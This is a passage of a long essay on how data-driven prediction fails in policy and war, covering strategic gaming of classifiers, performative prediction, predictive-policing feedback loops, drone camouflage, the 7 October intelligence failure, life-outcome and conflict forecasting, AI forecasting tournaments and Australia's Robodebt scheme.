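Economists who study a period when everyone expected 2 per cent inflation will find that unemployment (u) and inflation (π) fit the formula u = 6 − 0.5π perfectly. A government that trusts this formula may raise inflation to 6 per cent to bring unemployment down to 3 per cent. This works until people come to expect 6 per cent inflation. Unemployment then returns to 5 per cent, but inflation stays at 6. Lucas wanted economists to model what people want and know, so that they could work out how people would respond to a new policy. An army would find this hard, because it is usually still trying to find out what the enemy wants and knows.

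### Unread books

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies people who alter their own data to get a better decision. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might select applicants by how many books their parents own. Parents who learn of this can raise the count by buying books that nobody will read.

The paper describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. Contestant knows the rule and changes his data if acceptance is worth more to him than the change costs. Jury wants to classify people as they were before they changed their data.

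Suppose the school wants families that started with at least 100 books. Each book costs £10 and every family values a place at £500, so a family will buy up to 49 books to get in. If the school asks for 100 books, every family with 51 or more will qualify. If it asks for 149, a family with 100 will buy the other 49, but a family with 99 would need 50 and won't buy them. The school then admits exactly the families it wanted, although many of them have wasted money on books.

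The school needs to know what acceptance is worth to people. A family willing to spend £2,000 on a place can buy enough books to meet the higher requirement, even if it owned none before. Hardt and colleagues prove that a computer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs are as simple as the price of books. For costs in general, they prove that the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. In their test on spam from a Brazilian social network, a rule designed to account for gaming beat a standard classifier, even when spammers gamed only a little and the rule relied on a rough estimate of how hard gaming was for them.

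Good results on past data do not show that a developer has correctly anticipated how people will respond. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019) prove in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* that in the worst cases a developer can do nearly as well as any fixed rule would have done on the data she saw, yet much worse than a rule chosen with people's responses in mind.

States should therefore prefer evidence that is hard to fake. An enemy can repaint a lorry in an afternoon but cannot easily hide a shipyard. Keeping a system's decision rule secret helps less than it may seem to, because outsiders can often infer the rule from the decisions. Soldiers, for example, can see which of their vehicles the drones hit and work out how the targets are chosen.

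### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can change people's behaviour even if nobody is trying to game it. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce a general theory of predictions that affect what they predict.

Let θ stand for a model's weights. In ordinary training, the data come from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction, they depend on the model in use, so deploying θ produces data from D(θ). The model's error on the data it produces is

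PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ is the loss, such as the squared error, and Z is a case. An optimal model has the lowest PR(θ) of all. A stable model is the best one for the data that it produces itself, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged.

The two can differ, as the paper shows with a simple example of a biased coin. To apply the example to the bank, suppose that half of the borrowers are riskier, and that 60 per cent of them would default if everyone paid the same interest. For every 10 points by which the bank's forecast for this group exceeds 50 per cent, higher interest adds 3 points to the group's default rate. In the safer half, 40 per cent would default at equal interest, and every 10 points by which the forecast falls below 50 per cent lowers the default rate by 3 points, because the bank charges these borrowers less.

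The bank first forecasts a 60 per cent default rate for the riskier half, and 63 per cent default. It retrains and forecasts 63 per cent, and 63.9 per cent default. After a few more rounds the forecast settles at about 64.3 per cent, which is stable because it matches the actual default rate. The optimal forecast, however, is 75 per cent. Only 67.5 per cent then default, so the forecast is too high, but the average squared error falls from 0.230 to 0.225 because the higher interest has made this group's defaults more predictable. "Optimal" refers only to accuracy, which the bank improves here by driving more people into default.

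Retraining settles down in this example because each round changes the data less than the one before. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it always settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the weights change by a given amount. The curvature γ is the minimum sharpness with which the loss bends upwards around its lowest point. A larger γ keeps the best weights from moving far when the data change. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights or data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, a distance of 8 falls to at most 4 after one round and at most 2 after two. Under slightly different conditions, stable models also lie close to optimal ones.

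Retraining may never produce stable predictions if people respond too strongly to them. Suppose an enemy always takes whichever of two roads an army's model rates as less likely. The model predicts the northern road, so the enemy goes south. The army retrains the model on that journey and it predicts the southern road, so the enemy goes north, and the cycle repeats. A fifty-fifty forecast would have the lowest error, but retraining on the last journey never produces it.

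The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This may be roughly true of borrowers, but an enemy fooled by a trick in March may recognize it by June. The paper's test used real credit records with simulated responses, and nobody has a reliable way to measure ε for an enemy army before fighting it.

### Eleven incidents and ten

Police forces can create a similar loop by using their records to decide where to look for crime. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but by chance the police have recorded 11 incidents in the first and 10 in the second. Each day the only patrol goes to the district with the higher record and finds one incident. The record is 12 to 10 after the first day and 111 to 10 after a hundred days, so 92 per cent of recorded crime is in the first district. The forecast seems right every day because the patrol finds crime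 there. The patrol would have found just as much in the second district, but it never went there, so the record contains nothing that could correct the mistake.

A police force might avoid this by choosing which district to patrol at random, in proportion to recorded crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models that policy as an urn with 11 red balls and 10 black ones, where each colour represents a district. Each day the force draws a ball, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

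The share of red balls eventually settles, but where it settles depends on chance. If the urn starts with 11 red balls and 10 others, the final share averages 52 per cent over many runs, but about one run in three ends below 42 per cent or above 63 per cent. The result is worse if the districts differ even slightly. If patrols find crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 11 per cent of visits to the other, the second district eventually gets every patrol, although its fair share is about 52 per cent.

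Residents' reports weaken this loop, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports and discoveries count equally in the same example, the paper's formula gives the second district about 54 per cent of patrols, which is close to fair. The loop should therefore matter far more for drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves, than for burglaries, which victims report.

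Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the record by discarding more of the incidents discovered in districts that are patrolled more often. If patrols spend 90 per cent of their days in one of two districts, the force would discard 90 per cent of the incidents they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in the other. If patrols discover one incident a day in either district, 100 days would add nine incidents to each district's record. The force needs a log of where its patrols went, and the method works only if patrols discover crime in proportion to how much there is.

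### Oakland and Plainfield

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the published algorithm behind PredPol, a predictive policing product, on drug offences that police had recorded in Oakland, California. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reports that they found 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard than elsewhere. Public health data suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, and when the researchers added the crimes that extra patrols would discover, it targeted the same places even more.

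Lum's organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, argues in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that this second result does not depend on the estimates of drug use, because even representative records become unrepresentative once an algorithm directs the patrols. However, the simulation involved no real patrols and, as The Markup (2021) points out, no predictions that PredPol had issued.

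The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) later compared 23,631 real predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported there in 2018. Fewer than 100 of the predictions, under half a per cent, matched a reported crime in type, place and shift.

That percentage makes the software look worse than it was. It issued 80 predictions a day, while the town had only 336 crimes of the predicted types in nearly ten months. Even if each crime had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been about 1.4 per cent. The share of crimes the software anticipated is a fairer measure. The Markup (2023), in a separate account of its method, puts that share at 34 out of 336, or 10 per cent, which is still poor for software the town was paying for.

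Plainfield provides little evidence about the feedback loop, because its police said they never used the predictions to direct patrols. An earlier comparison of 11 police departments found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with and without a prediction. Either the loop was weak or officers were ignoring the software. Only one of 38 departments gave the reporters enough patrol data to investigate further, and a force without such data can't apply the proposed remedy either.

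PredPol's developers had more favourable results in randomised trials published in 2015. Their algorithm predicted about 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did in Los Angeles, and about 1.4 times as much in Kent, England. A 2018 study of the Los Angeles trial found no significant difference between the two methods in the racial make-up of arrests. But the analysts worked from police records too, so the comparison cannot show whether both methods inherited the same bias.

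Los Angeles stopped using PredPol's crime prediction software in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells patrol-management software, hired Geolitica's engineers but told The Markup that it had not bought the crime prediction code. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI that uses only a profile or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime, but the ban does not cover predictions about places. The British government announced in August 2025 that it wanted an AI-driven crime map of England and Wales by 2030. Much of that map's value will depend on how the police treat incidents they discover themselves.

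### Stripes and wooden rocket launchers

An army has a strong reason to study how the enemy finds its vehicles, whereas a burglar may not even know that the police use an algorithm. In 2026 Ukraine began using AI-assisted drones to hit Russian lorries, fuel tankers and trains as far as 150 miles behind the front (The War Zone, *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*). Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that Russian forces responded by painting black and white stripes on vehicles.

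Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, explains in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026) that stripes on Russian vehicles confuse the software in Ukrainian drones because they make the vehicles look unlike its training images. He expects any one pattern to have "a brief shelf life", because the Ukrainians can retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. The Russians can then change the pattern.

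Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. The Institute for the Study of War describes another case, in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle and then struck a pile of debris.

Ukraine's defence ministry is more positive, claiming that its software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also says such software can see through camouflage that can fool the human eye, if it constantly receives new data. The ministry has an interest in praising its own weapons, whereas Matviyuk was admitting a weakness in a technology his industry sells. But he gave no figure for how often human pilots spot the same camouflaged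 vehicles, so his remark doesn't show that the machines do worse.

People fall for decoys. In August 2022, The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American rocket launchers and that Russian drone operators had mistaken them for real ones. A Ukrainian official said the copies drew at least ten cruise missiles within a few weeks.

A disguise that fools software may not fool people, and vice versa. A striped lorry is conspicuous to a person, while a wooden launcher that looks real has no warm engine for a heat sensor to detect. An army that uses both people and software to check targets forces the enemy to make a disguise that fools both. If it relies on software alone, every drone with the same model will make the same mistake, so the enemy needs to find only one pattern that works. Human pilots differ from one another, and some will probably notice something odd.

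### How fast is fast enough?

Defenders of these systems can reply that retraining will keep pace with the enemy, and the theory gives them some support. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) summarises earlier results as showing that repeated retraining overcomes strategic behaviour under the right conditions. An adaptive enemy is likely to break those conditions, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) confirms that the guarantee disappears if any of them fails. But even without settling on a stable model, the software can meet an army's needs if it is useful for most of the time between one enemy change and the next.

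Suppose the software finds 80 per cent of vehicles in a paint scheme it has learned and 30 per cent in a new one. Suppose also that engineers need ten days to collect pictures and retrain it. If the enemy changes the paint every 30 days, the software will find about 63 per cent on average. If the enemy changes it every ten days, the software will always be one scheme behind and find only 30 per cent. But repainting thousands of lorries takes time and labour, so the enemy may be unable to do it that often.

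The best figures from Ukraine concern a different countermeasure, radio jamming. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The drones no longer needed a stable radio link, which Russian jamming often cut. This is strong evidence that AI can overcome jamming, but it does not show how well the software copes with camouflage.

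Fighting also produces the data for retraining. SkyFall, a Ukrainian maker of drones that intercept other drones, trains its software on 10,000 combat videos and told DroneXL (2026) that it could never have flown enough practice targets to replace them. However, combat videos can mislead in the same way as police records. If a drone flies past a striped lorry without recognising it, the software records nothing, just as a patrol records nothing in a district it never visits. Someone has to watch the footage to find what the software missed.

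### The warnings before 7 October

Both armies in Ukraine have had years to learn from their mistakes, but Israel had no such chance on 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas crossed from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

Less than two years earlier, Israel had completed a barrier around Gaza with cameras, radar, underground sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. At the start of the attack, Hamas drones dropped explosives on cameras, guns and communication towers, and soldiers in the control rooms lost much of their view. CNN reported that a small group of Hamas planners had evaded Israeli eavesdropping by using wired telephones in the tunnels for two years. According to The New York Times, Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, had stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios a year earlier because it considered this a waste of effort.

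Hamas had stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza, and had shown interest in more permits for Gazans to work in Israel. Israeli officials took this as a sign that Hamas wanted calm. As with the quiet villages, the same observations also fitted the opposite explanation, but this time Hamas had a reason to mislead the people observing it.

The rival explanation is that Israel had enough information but dismissed it. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan more than a year before the attack. Officers called the plan "Jericho Wall". In July 2023 an analyst at Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Young soldiers who watched the border cameras had also reported unusual activity.

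Official inquiries largely support this explanation. The army's investigation, published in February 2025, found that military intelligence had assumed for years that Hamas did not want a large war, and had considered the plan unrealistic. On the night before the attack, officers noticed that Hamas members had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards, but found reassuring explanations. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, admitted in March 2025 that it had mishandled the plan and that there were gaps in its use of human sources in Gaza. A panel of retired officers under Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's work that November and concluded that the army had failed to raise the alarm despite having exceptionally good intelligence.

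The agencies ran these inquiries themselves or the army commissioned them, and the admissions are more credible because agencies have reasons to play down their faults. The sensors and intercepts failed during the attack, and relying less on technical sources and more on human ones might have given a clearer warning. But Israel's intelligence services had collected the most important document, and their officers misjudged it. The case is better evidence about commanders' assumptions than about data-driven AI, since the main findings do not concern any learned model's output.

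A model might have made the same error. In the years before the attack, Hamas had held many exercises without invading, and its members had previously activated SIM cards without attacking. A system trained on that history would have learned that such signs were usually harmless. A language model given both the plan and reports of the exercise might have detected the match, but the analyst had also noticed it, and the difficulty was getting a commander to act on it.

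Egypt and Syria had surprised Israel in a similar way in October 1973, when AI played no part. Egypt had repeatedly mobilised its army for exercises, so another mobilisation caused little alarm. The Agranat Commission, a state inquiry, found that intelligence officers had many warning signs but held to a theory that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel.

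Retraining could not have helped on either occasion, because there was no example of the attack to train on until it happened. Israeli officers in 2023 could have asked the analyst what else Hamas would have to do if the plan was real, and then looked for it where Hamas did not expect them to look.

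## How well data predict lives and conflicts

A surprise attack by an enemy who hides his plans is among the hardest things for a state to predict. A child's performance at school should be much easier to predict, because models can learn from thousands of similar children whose families have little reason to mislead the people collecting the data. If models still predict it badly, deception can't be the reason.

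### Four thousand families

The Fragile Families study follows children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. By the time the children were nine, researchers had interviewed their parents and teachers, tested the children and visited their homes. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on a project that let anyone use these data to try to predict the children's lives at 15.

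Participants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families. They had to predict six outcomes: the child's grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, whether the main carer had been laid off, and whether the carer had joined a job training scheme. Participants also received the outcomes for half the families to train their models, and the organisers kept the rest for testing. 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many of them using machine learning.

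The organisers scored each team by comparing its squared errors with those of someone who predicts the average for every family:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of predicting the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. The score of 0.19 for grades means that the winning model's typical error was only 10 per cent smaller than the error from giving every child the same average grade.

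The organisers also built a simple model with four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome, or a close proxy for it, measured at age nine. This model did only slightly worse than the winners and beat many of the other entries. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so the teams mostly failed on the same families.

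Because those six outcomes could have been an unlucky choice, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain in R² over a model with a single variable was only 0.01. The outcomes predicted better were mostly ones that change slowly or predictably, such as height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

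Welfare agencies' models may predict better than those of Cantrell and colleagues, because agencies often predict only weeks or months ahead and have records on many more people. The agencies' models may also predict worse, because agencies usually know less about each person and because conditions change after a model is trained. Cantrell and colleagues did not face such changes, since they trained and tested their models on children of the same age in the same years.

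### Bad luck or missing facts

Sara McLanahan, who helped to lead the challenge, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck matters a great deal in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables. A government can collect missing variables, but more data will not help it predict luck.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for the answer by interviewing 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades the best model had got badly wrong. They also divided the model's error into two parts. If X is everything on record about a child, Y is the child's grade average and f(X) is the prediction, then

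E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y|X])²]

The first term on the right measures how much children with identical records differ from one another. The second is the squared distance between the prediction and those children's average. Suppose half of the children with a certain record have an outcome of 2 and the other half have an outcome of 4. Their mean is 3 and their variance is 1. A model that predicts 2.5 for all of them has an expected squared error of 1.25. Training on more families could remove 0.25 of this error, but the other 1 will remain as long as these children's records are identical.

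Lundberg and colleagues call the remaining part "irreducible error". It includes error from both chance and missing information, and the interviews provided examples of each. The name can mislead because better records would reduce the error from missing information.

Some of the decisive events happened after the records stopped, when the children were nine. Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle and eventually dropped out of high school. Charles attended an online school and usually did well, but in the term when the study asked about his grades, he was working in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades averaged 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15.

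Other facts existed early enough to inform the predictions but were missing from the data. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities, and Lola did much better than predicted. Hennessey told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options, but the data did not show that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. Hennessey averaged 1.25, below the model's prediction of 2.71.

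The researchers did not tell the main interviewer the child's grades beforehand, because anyone who knows how a life turned out can find a story to explain it. Forty families are too few to show how much each kind of error contributes, but the interviews didn't reveal any short list of questions that would have fixed the predictions. The missing facts differed from family to family, and adding thousands more variables to capture them would make it harder for a model to learn which ones matter.

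### Asking people what they intend

The role of chance is easier to measure when some of it is biological. In *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey with known outcomes for only 987 people. Others used government registers of incomes, jobs, homes and family ties, and could train their models on about 4 million people.

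The best register model identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child, but only 55 per cent of the people it predicted would have a child did. For the best survey model, the figures were 66 and 91 per cent. Part of the gap between the models arose because births were more common among the survey's respondents. After the researchers corrected for that, the two models performed similarly, though the survey model still made smaller errors when both were tested on the same people.

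The survey owed much of its success to a question about whether and when people intended to have children. A model that used only the answer did better than most of the survey entries. As with the teacher in the hundred villages, one well-chosen observation took the place of a great many records. A government can't expect an enemy general to answer such questions. It can ask its own citizens, though they may answer less frankly if a benefit depends on what they say.

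Sivak and colleagues then simulated a population in which everyone's intentions are known and everyone acts on them, leaving only conception, miscarriage and failed contraception to chance. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of births a model predicts with the share of its predicted births that happen, and has a maximum of 1. The best possible model scored between 0.86 and 0.94 in the simulated survey, depending on how often contraception failed. The best model for the real survey scored 0.76.

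Chance therefore limits prediction, but the models had not reached the limit set by biology alone. The rest of the gap could come from missing facts, poor methods or other kinds of luck, such as meeting a partner or losing a job. Data on more people would probably not close it, because the register model hardly improved when trained on more than about 100,000 people.

### War by the month

Forecasters of war usually arrange history in a table with one row for each country in each month. A row might contain the number of recent battle deaths, the size of the population, the state of the economy and whether neighbouring countries are at war. The model learns how these relate to deaths in later months. (The counts rely heavily on news reports, with the gaps that Weidmann found.)

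Both war and peace tend to continue, so a simple forecast of "no change" is hard to beat. Suppose that 25 of 190 countries are at war in June, and that by July one war has ended and another has begun. A forecast of no change would be right about 188 countries, or 99 per cent, but would miss the only outbreak. A model with 98 per cent accuracy would therefore be less accurate than a forecast that needs only last month's list of countries at war.

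Predicting the number of deaths is also difficult because a few escalations account for most of the error. If a country goes from 50 deaths a month to 5,000, the no-change forecast has a squared error of about 24.5 million. A hundred other countries that each differ from the forecast by 100 deaths together add only 1 million. A forecaster who gives a single number has to choose between missing the escalation and raising false alarms elsewhere. Giving the probability of each level of violence is more useful.

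In its latest competition, ViEWS, a forecasting project run from Uppsala and Oslo, asked teams to predict the number of conflict fatalities and state how uncertain their predictions were (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*). According to one of the entries, *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), teams had to submit forecasts by the end of June 2024 for every country and every month from July 2024 to June 2025. The organisers' paper came out at the start of that period, so it contains no results on how accurate the forecasts were.

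The previous ViEWS competition asked entrants to forecast changes in the number of conflict deaths in Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. The organisers reported that a combination of the entries did better than the average entry. Combining entries had not helped much in the Fragile Families Challenge, so the war models probably differed more in what they had learned. But a ministry would want to know whether the combination also beat a forecast of "no change", which is a higher standard than beating the average entry.

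### Answers hidden in the data

Between 2016 and 2019, several papers claimed that complex machine learning models could predict civil war almost perfectly. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) checked 12 papers on predicting civil war and found errors in four. Those four were the only ones that claimed complex models did better than logistic regression, a much older method that adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability.

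The cause was leakage: information from the test set had entered the training data, which can happen by accident. Suppose a country's income for 1997 is missing, and a researcher fills the gap with software that estimates it from all the other columns, including the one that records whether a war broke out. The software will tend to fill in a lower income if there was a war. A model can then infer the war from the income, so it will do very well in testing. It will do much worse at predicting next year's wars, because no one yet knows whether they will happen and the income data can't reflect them.

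After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression. As with the predictions about families, the extra complexity improved the results very little. Logistic regression may still predict civil war reasonably well, so this finding doesn't mean that civil war is unpredictable. Requiring forecasters to submit their predictions before the event, as ViEWS did, prevents this kind of leakage.

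### The clinician and the formula

None of these tests shows that people would have done better. When psychologists have compared people with formulas, people have usually predicted less accurately. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on matters such as whether a student would succeed or a prisoner would reoffend. In all but one, the rules did about as well as the experts or better.

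In a later review of 136 studies, published in 2000, William Grove and colleagues also found that formulas were more accurate than people, by about 10 per cent on average. Formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, while people were clearly better in 6 to 16 per cent. In their meta-analysis, Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a 13 per cent advantage for formulas in the most rigorous set of comparisons.

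Grove found that experts did worse relative to formulas when they had interviewed the person concerned. An interview may reveal a vital fact, but it also leaves impressions that experts weigh badly. It may be better for officers to record what they learn from interviews and let a formula combine it with the other information.

Meehl allowed for exceptions to a formula's predictions. If a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore it. But in 1989 Meehl and two colleagues warned that experts find too many such exceptions. Most of the studies concern patients, students and prisoners, who arrive in large numbers and whose outcomes become known. There are far fewer cases of strategic surprise for training experts or building formulas.

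Decisions based on poor predictions can still be better than those people make without them. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Jon Kleinberg and others that a model could cut the number of defendants held before trial by 40 per cent without increasing crime. This estimate is compatible with the Fragile Families results, because a judge deciding on bail also has to predict what the defendant will do, and may do so less accurately than a model.

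### Scoring a forecast

To compare forecasters fairly, one needs a score that rewards them for saying what they believe. The usual choice is the Brier score. If p is the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = (p − o)²

and lower is better. Suppose she gives a 70 per cent chance that two countries will sign a ceasefire by 1 June. If they sign, she scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If they don't, she scores 0.7², or 0.49. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time.

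A forecaster who exaggerates her confidence should expect a worse Brier score. If the chance of an event really is 70 per cent and she says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 90 per cent to sound more decisive, it worsens to 0.25, the same score she would get by saying 50 per cent.

A low score may only mean that the events were rare. About 6 per cent of the families in the training data for the Fragile Families Challenge had been evicted. A forecast that gives every family a 6 per cent chance of eviction will score about 0.056, which looks excellent even though the forecast doesn't distinguish between families. Forecasters therefore often report how much lower a model's score is than that of such a baseline. A model that scores 0.054 is only 4 per cent lower. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the R² figures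 for the challenge's yes-or-no outcomes are reductions of this kind, and are hard to compare when one outcome is much rarer than another.

### A machine wins the cup

Forecasting tournaments use such scores to find people with unusual skill, the best of whom are known as superforecasters. According to research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters can tell which events will happen as reliably 300 days in advance as ordinary forecasters can 60 days in advance.

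Until recently, skilled human forecasters also beat AI comfortably. *ForecastBench* (2024) tested language models only on questions whose answers nobody knew yet, so the models could not have read the answers during training. They did worse than superforecasters. In May 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus titled the results of its own contest "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots" (cited in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, 2026). In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still put its professional forecasters ahead, but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

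AI may be ahead of that schedule. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. On 5 September, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

AI forecasting systems are usually ordinary language models with software that guides them through a long search for evidence. Some developers have models from several companies investigate parts of a question and then debate the answer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, reports that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The author used to think that forecasting required a feel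 for how things tend to go, which people acquire from experience. He now thinks this matters less, because a machine has time to look up the history where people rely on a hunch.

He also qualifies the results. He uses "parity" to mean that the data could not distinguish the two groups, which is weaker than showing that they are equal, and he compares the tournament wins to exhibition matches. Luck also helps determine which of hundreds of entrants wins, as it does which battalion scores highest. Three places in the top five are better evidence, but equal skill would produce about the same result if half the entrants were machines.

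Comparisons between AI and human forecasters can be small. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that used 200 questions and another that compared AI with about ten experts on roughly 100. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes some of the questions, such as those on chess players' ratings and podcast rankings, for having little to do with important decisions.

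Even so, the results are evidence against the strongest claim against data-driven AI, that systems built from past data must do worse than people in new situations. Each question was about an event that had not yet happened, and the machines forecast about as well as the best people available. However, the September cup's questions were due to be resolved within the season, which left little time for the kind of event that upset Bella's life. Success over a few months is weaker evidence that machines can predict wars several years away, which superforecasters also struggle to foresee.

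### Questions that nobody set

A forecasting tournament scores only the questions its organisers thought to ask. If they ask a hundred questions about existing crises and none about the country where the next war starts, a forecaster can get a perfect score without giving any warning of that war.

AI can help with forecasting by writing questions as well as answering them. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, which has worked for the British government, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models already write questions. But a model could produce a thousand questions about possible attacks and correctly give each attack a 1 per cent chance. About ten of the attacks would happen, and a ministry that could prepare for only twenty of the thousand would still have to choose which ones.

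Organisers also need questions with a definite answer, while governments often have vague aims. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* tests whether a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold would succeed by asking an AI forecaster how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. After five minutes, the forecaster answered 7 per cent. It also warned that the United States does not routinely count colds, so nobody may be able to tell whether the rate has halved. A government that wanted to know whether a campaign had weakened the enemy would also have to choose a number to measure, and that number would be a proxy with the usual faults.

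A government's own actions can also make a forecast hard to judge. If the government receives a 60 per cent forecast of war, sends mediators and prevents the war, the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.36, although it may have been correct when the forecaster made it. The government needed separate estimates of how likely war was with mediators and without them.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") about a year before the article appeared. AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to the author expected AI to improve gradually but thought it was still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is working on a better test.

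Even a correct answer to a conditional question may not tell a government what its policy would do. Suppose there are 100 crises. Twenty are severe, and 40 per cent of these lead to war. The other 80 are mild, and 5 per cent of these lead to war. A government imposes sanctions in every severe crisis and in none of the mild ones, and the sanctions have no effect. A forecaster who says that the chance of war is 40 per cent with sanctions and 5 per cent without them will be right, and her Brier score will reflect it. But a minister would be wrong to conclude that sanctions make war eight times as likely. To find out what sanctions do, researchers have to compare crises that were equally severe beforehand, as Dell and Querubin did with hamlets whose ratings fell just above or below a rounding point.

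## Benefits, fraud detection and borders

Governments often have good records on which to base decisions about their citizens. A tax office has records of what people earned in a year, and a welfare agency has records of what it paid them. Comparing the two should reveal overpayments without any forecasting. The Australian government tried this from 2015 to 2019 in a scheme known as Robodebt. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

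### Thirteen fortnights of work

Robodebt used no machine learning. The Department of Human Services spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights. It then based the debt on the difference between this average and the income the person had reported while receiving benefits, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Her $26,000 for the year averages $1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit is $600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned (the real rules are more complicated). She was entitled to the $600 she received in each fortnight without work. But someone earning $1,000 would be entitled to only $100, so a calculation using her average income finds an overpayment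 of $500 in each of those 13 fortnights. She gets a bill for $6,500 that she does not owe.

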